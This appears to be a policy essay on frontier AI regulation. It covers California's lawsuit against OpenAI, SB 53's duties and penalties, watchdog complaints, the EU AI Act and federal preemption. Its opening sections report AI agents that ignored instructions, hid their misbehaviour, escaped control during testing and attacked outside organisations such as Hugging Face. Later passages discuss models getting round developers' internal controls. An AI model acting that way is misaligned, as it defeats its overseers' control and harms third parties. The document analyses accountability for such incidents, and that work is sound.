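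Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety and security while its models ignored instructions, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other organisations. He also argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight.

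OpenAI reported to California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders.

California is asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a fine of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total fine would depend mainly on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation by each defendant, they would total $5 billion. The court-ordered changes could cost OpenAI more than either fine if they slowed its research.

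OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit also shows that evidence can be hard to obtain even with legal powers. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Whichever account is right, a judge can now order the company to hand over more, which the researchers who scored its voluntary commitments could not do.

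Most other state cases concern direct harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). In October, eight more attorneys general brought consumer protection claims. The Associated Press describes allegations that the chatbot harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. Harm to an identifiable user fits consumer law more easily than a broken promise about the security of a test environment, so these cases may succeed even if California's deception claim fails.

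### How SB 53 binds developers to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, removes the need to show that a consumer was misled. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

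The law works in four steps, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains:

1. The developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks and reviews it at least once a year.
2. It publishes a report on each new model before release. It also sends the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
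3. It reports a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an authority within 24 hours.
4. If the developer fails in these duties, breaks its framework or makes materially false statements about following it, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Members of the public cannot sue over a breach, but employees who report catastrophic risks can sue if the company retaliates against them. This protection should make some breaches easier to detect.

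California's AI safety legislation defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

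*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. Legislators do not have to decide now which safeguards will work on future models, and they can use what companies disclose to write better rules later.

### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to make fewer. Suppose a developer's framework promises monthly retests of each of its ten models, or 120 tests a year. If staff miss 2% of them, the company breaks its framework 2.4 times a year on average, and could owe up to $2.4 million if the state detected and fully punished every lapse. If the framework promised only "periodic" retests, the same lapses would probably not violate it. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording, even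 though the public would learn much more from the first.

SB 53 limits this incentive by requiring every framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds and applies safeguards. A developer cannot avoid liability by publishing nothing, but it still decides how demanding its thresholds and safeguards are, and it may change them. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder for the developer to weaken its commitments without the public knowing, but does not prevent it from weakening them.

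The maximum fine may also be too small to stop a company from breaking a promise that is expensive to keep. In the example from the first section, outside testing cost $20 million. Even if the state were certain to detect and punish a company that skipped the testing, the fine for one violation would be at most $1 million. Skipping it would still save the company money unless it expected at least $19 million in other losses, such as damage to its reputation. SB 53 can therefore discourage careless breaches of cheap promises more easily than deliberate breaches when a valuable release is at stake.

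Companies may respond to such laws as OpenAI did in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Having two documents could help regulators find the legally relevant parts. It could also let OpenAI keep its more ambitious promises in a document it considers voluntary, but a court might reject that distinction if both documents describe how OpenAI manages the same risks.

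### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI placed in the "High" category for cybersecurity. The group claimed that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that the company's own framework required against deception and sabotage by a model.

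*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over whether a High cyber rating alone was enough to require these safeguards. OpenAI said they were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. But OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement.

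Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI clarified the wording in its safety report, which it published at the same time as the model.

Wang and colleagues encountered the same problem when companies interpreted their own White House commitments. SB 53 could solve it if someone brings a case, because a judge can then decide what a framework means even if the company disagrees. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

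In September 2026, the Midas Project made a further accusation, this time based on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The group said that OpenAI had not published ratings on these tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which relayed a report by Fortune.

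OpenAI denied breaking the law and pointed to its published risk evaluations. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead and placed Astra in the highest category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project replied that this older framework has no separate rating for loss of control, the risk that had become most prominent after the summer's incidents.

Whether OpenAI broke the law would depend partly on whether its framework promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them. If the framework promised only to assign them, OpenAI might have done so privately. The attorney general could find out by asking for the records, while a watchdog can only point out that the tiers are missing from public documents. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, commented in February on "how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own plan and change it. These cases suggest that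 even companies that write their own plans can struggle to follow them clearly enough to satisfy outsiders.

### What the law missed in its first year

SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents in the attack were not reported to have hurt anyone. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought it was a mistake that it did not apply. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

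In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protections against models getting round a developer's internal controls. These changes would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face much better, because the law would apply even if no one had been injured.

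A wider definition would not give the state a way to verify what companies report. SB 1047 had included outside audits, but SB 53 does not, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaints fit this prediction, since they came from outsiders who compared two sets of public documents and noticed that something was missing.

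No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. The attorney general may have confidential investigations open, and companies may also have behaved better because of the law. But when California sued over frontier safety, the claims reported in the press relied on older, broader laws.

### What signing the EU Code gives a company

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must document their models, give information to companies that build on them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

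These duties apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary Code of Practice, so Meta still has to comply with the Act even though it refused to sign. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which makes compliance more predictable for them and should reduce their paperwork. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and it can expect more requests for information.

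To fine a signatory that breaks the Code, the Commission must establish that the company breached the Act itself. The Code makes this easier, because the company has already accepted a description of adequate compliance. If it departs from that description, it needs another way to prove that its safeguards are good enough.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can:

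1. require a developer to provide documents and information
2. evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including through access to the source code
3. require changes, or order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
4. impose a fine.

A company can also be fined for supplying false information or refusing access. Under the EU AI Act, a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while fines under SB 53 would reach a similar sum only after hundreds of separate violations. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

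The Act requires officials to protect confidential business information, so outsiders may not learn about a request for documents unless the Commission or the company announces it. The powers therefore give the Commission much more information than they give the public. They make the Commission a real forum in Bovens' terms, even if it asks most of its questions in private.

The EU approach also weakens the incentive to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer can lower its risk of a violation by promising less, but the AI Act requires it to reduce systemic risk even if it refuses the Code or interprets it narrowly. However, duties such as reducing risk to an acceptable level are open to interpretation, and the first companies to face enforcement will probably contest their meaning in court.

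### How other laws compare

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows much of California's design but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeated violations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with the Code as one way to show it |
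| Outside checks | No required audit | No required audit | Outside evaluations under the Code, with exceptions |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

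One incident could fall under several laws with different reporting deadlines. A company that discovered a serious cyberattack by its model on 1 March might have to report it to New York by 4 March and, under the Code, to the EU by 6 March, but would have until 16 March in California. The longer Californian deadline would help it little, since it would already have written a report for New York. But each law defines a reportable incident differently, so the company might have to report an attack under one law and not another.

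OpenAI used state measures, including Illinois' SB 315, as a basis for its federal proposals in June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If enough states impose similar duties, a developer may find it simplest to follow the strictest version everywhere, much as makers of connected devices published the same policy for British and American customers.

Two Californian bills from 2025 addressed outside checks more directly. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have rewarded companies for submitting to checks, but a lenient certifier could have shielded the developer of a dangerous model from liability. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their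 misconduct. It would not have required frontier developers to hire an auditor, so it would have worked best alongside a law that did.

### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that operate across the United States would prefer one set of rules to several. Federal law can override state law, and the federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without agreeing on a replacement. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

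On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on whether courts accept these challenges or Congress acts. The Federal Communications Commission had also suggested using its own powers to override state AI laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General, 2025) describes a letter from 24 attorneys general opposing this.

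Wiener said it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI risks while telling states to do nothing either. He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard. ARI disagreed, arguing that a federal copy would extend SB 53's lack of verification to the whole country and, if it also overrode state laws, could prevent states from adding stronger checks.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress turn recent state requirements into a national framework, an approach it called "reverse federalism". That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft under discussion, the Great American AI Act. Federal policymakers were still considering such questions in November, when Ziosi published advice for California on putting SB 53 into practice.

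### Whether existing law is enough

The White House presented the Accord as a way for companies to police themselves, and the Cato Institute welcomed an approach without government licences. Supporters of this view can point out that companies that cause harm or mislead customers already face lawsuits. Courts can also deal with conduct that legislators did not foresee. California, for instance, could sue over the Hugging Face attack under general laws not written for AI.

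Existing law mostly acts after something has gone wrong. California's suit came four months after the attack, and a judgement could take years. That delay may be acceptable for a misleading advertisement, but compensation and fines would do little to repair a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Deception law also depends on what companies choose to say. A developer that makes no safety promises has nothing to misrepresent, so strict enforcement could lead careful companies to promise less while leaving careless, silent rivals untouched.

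Binding duties can require developers to disclose information before harm occurs, and several developers have supported some duties of this kind. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI asked California to expand the law after the Hugging Face attack. A developer that already monitors its agents has less to fear from a rule that requires every developer to do so. In the two-developer race described earlier, it also benefits if its rival can no longer save time by defecting.

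The two approaches can also work together. A mandatory incident report can give the FTC evidence that a company's public claims were false, and a court's interpretation of a vague promise can help legislators write a clearer rule. The stronger argument for new law is that it would get regulators information, because existing law already provides many ways to punish a company once a regulator can prove what happened.

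### Whether binding rules favour large companies

OpenAI's request for a stricter law raised suspicion that it wanted a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that keep smaller competitors out. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's aim.

Fixed costs give this objection some force. Suppose monitoring, reporting and legal advice cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. Investors might hesitate to fund the smaller company even if its models were just as safe.

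SB 53 avoids most of this problem because its framework duties and fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish reports on their models and disclose critical incidents, but training a model with 10²⁶ operations already costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Each developer also writes its own framework, so a rich developer cannot raise a rival's costs by promising more.

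The objection applies more strongly to the amendments OpenAI requested, because a common duty to monitor training would require a new competitor to buy or build tools that OpenAI may already have. But an escaped agent can attack other organisations however small its developer's revenue, so exempting smaller companies completely could leave a serious gap. A law could instead let smaller companies use shared monitoring services, and could base the amount of monitoring on what a model can do. A company with a weak model would then not have to pay for controls designed for Astra.
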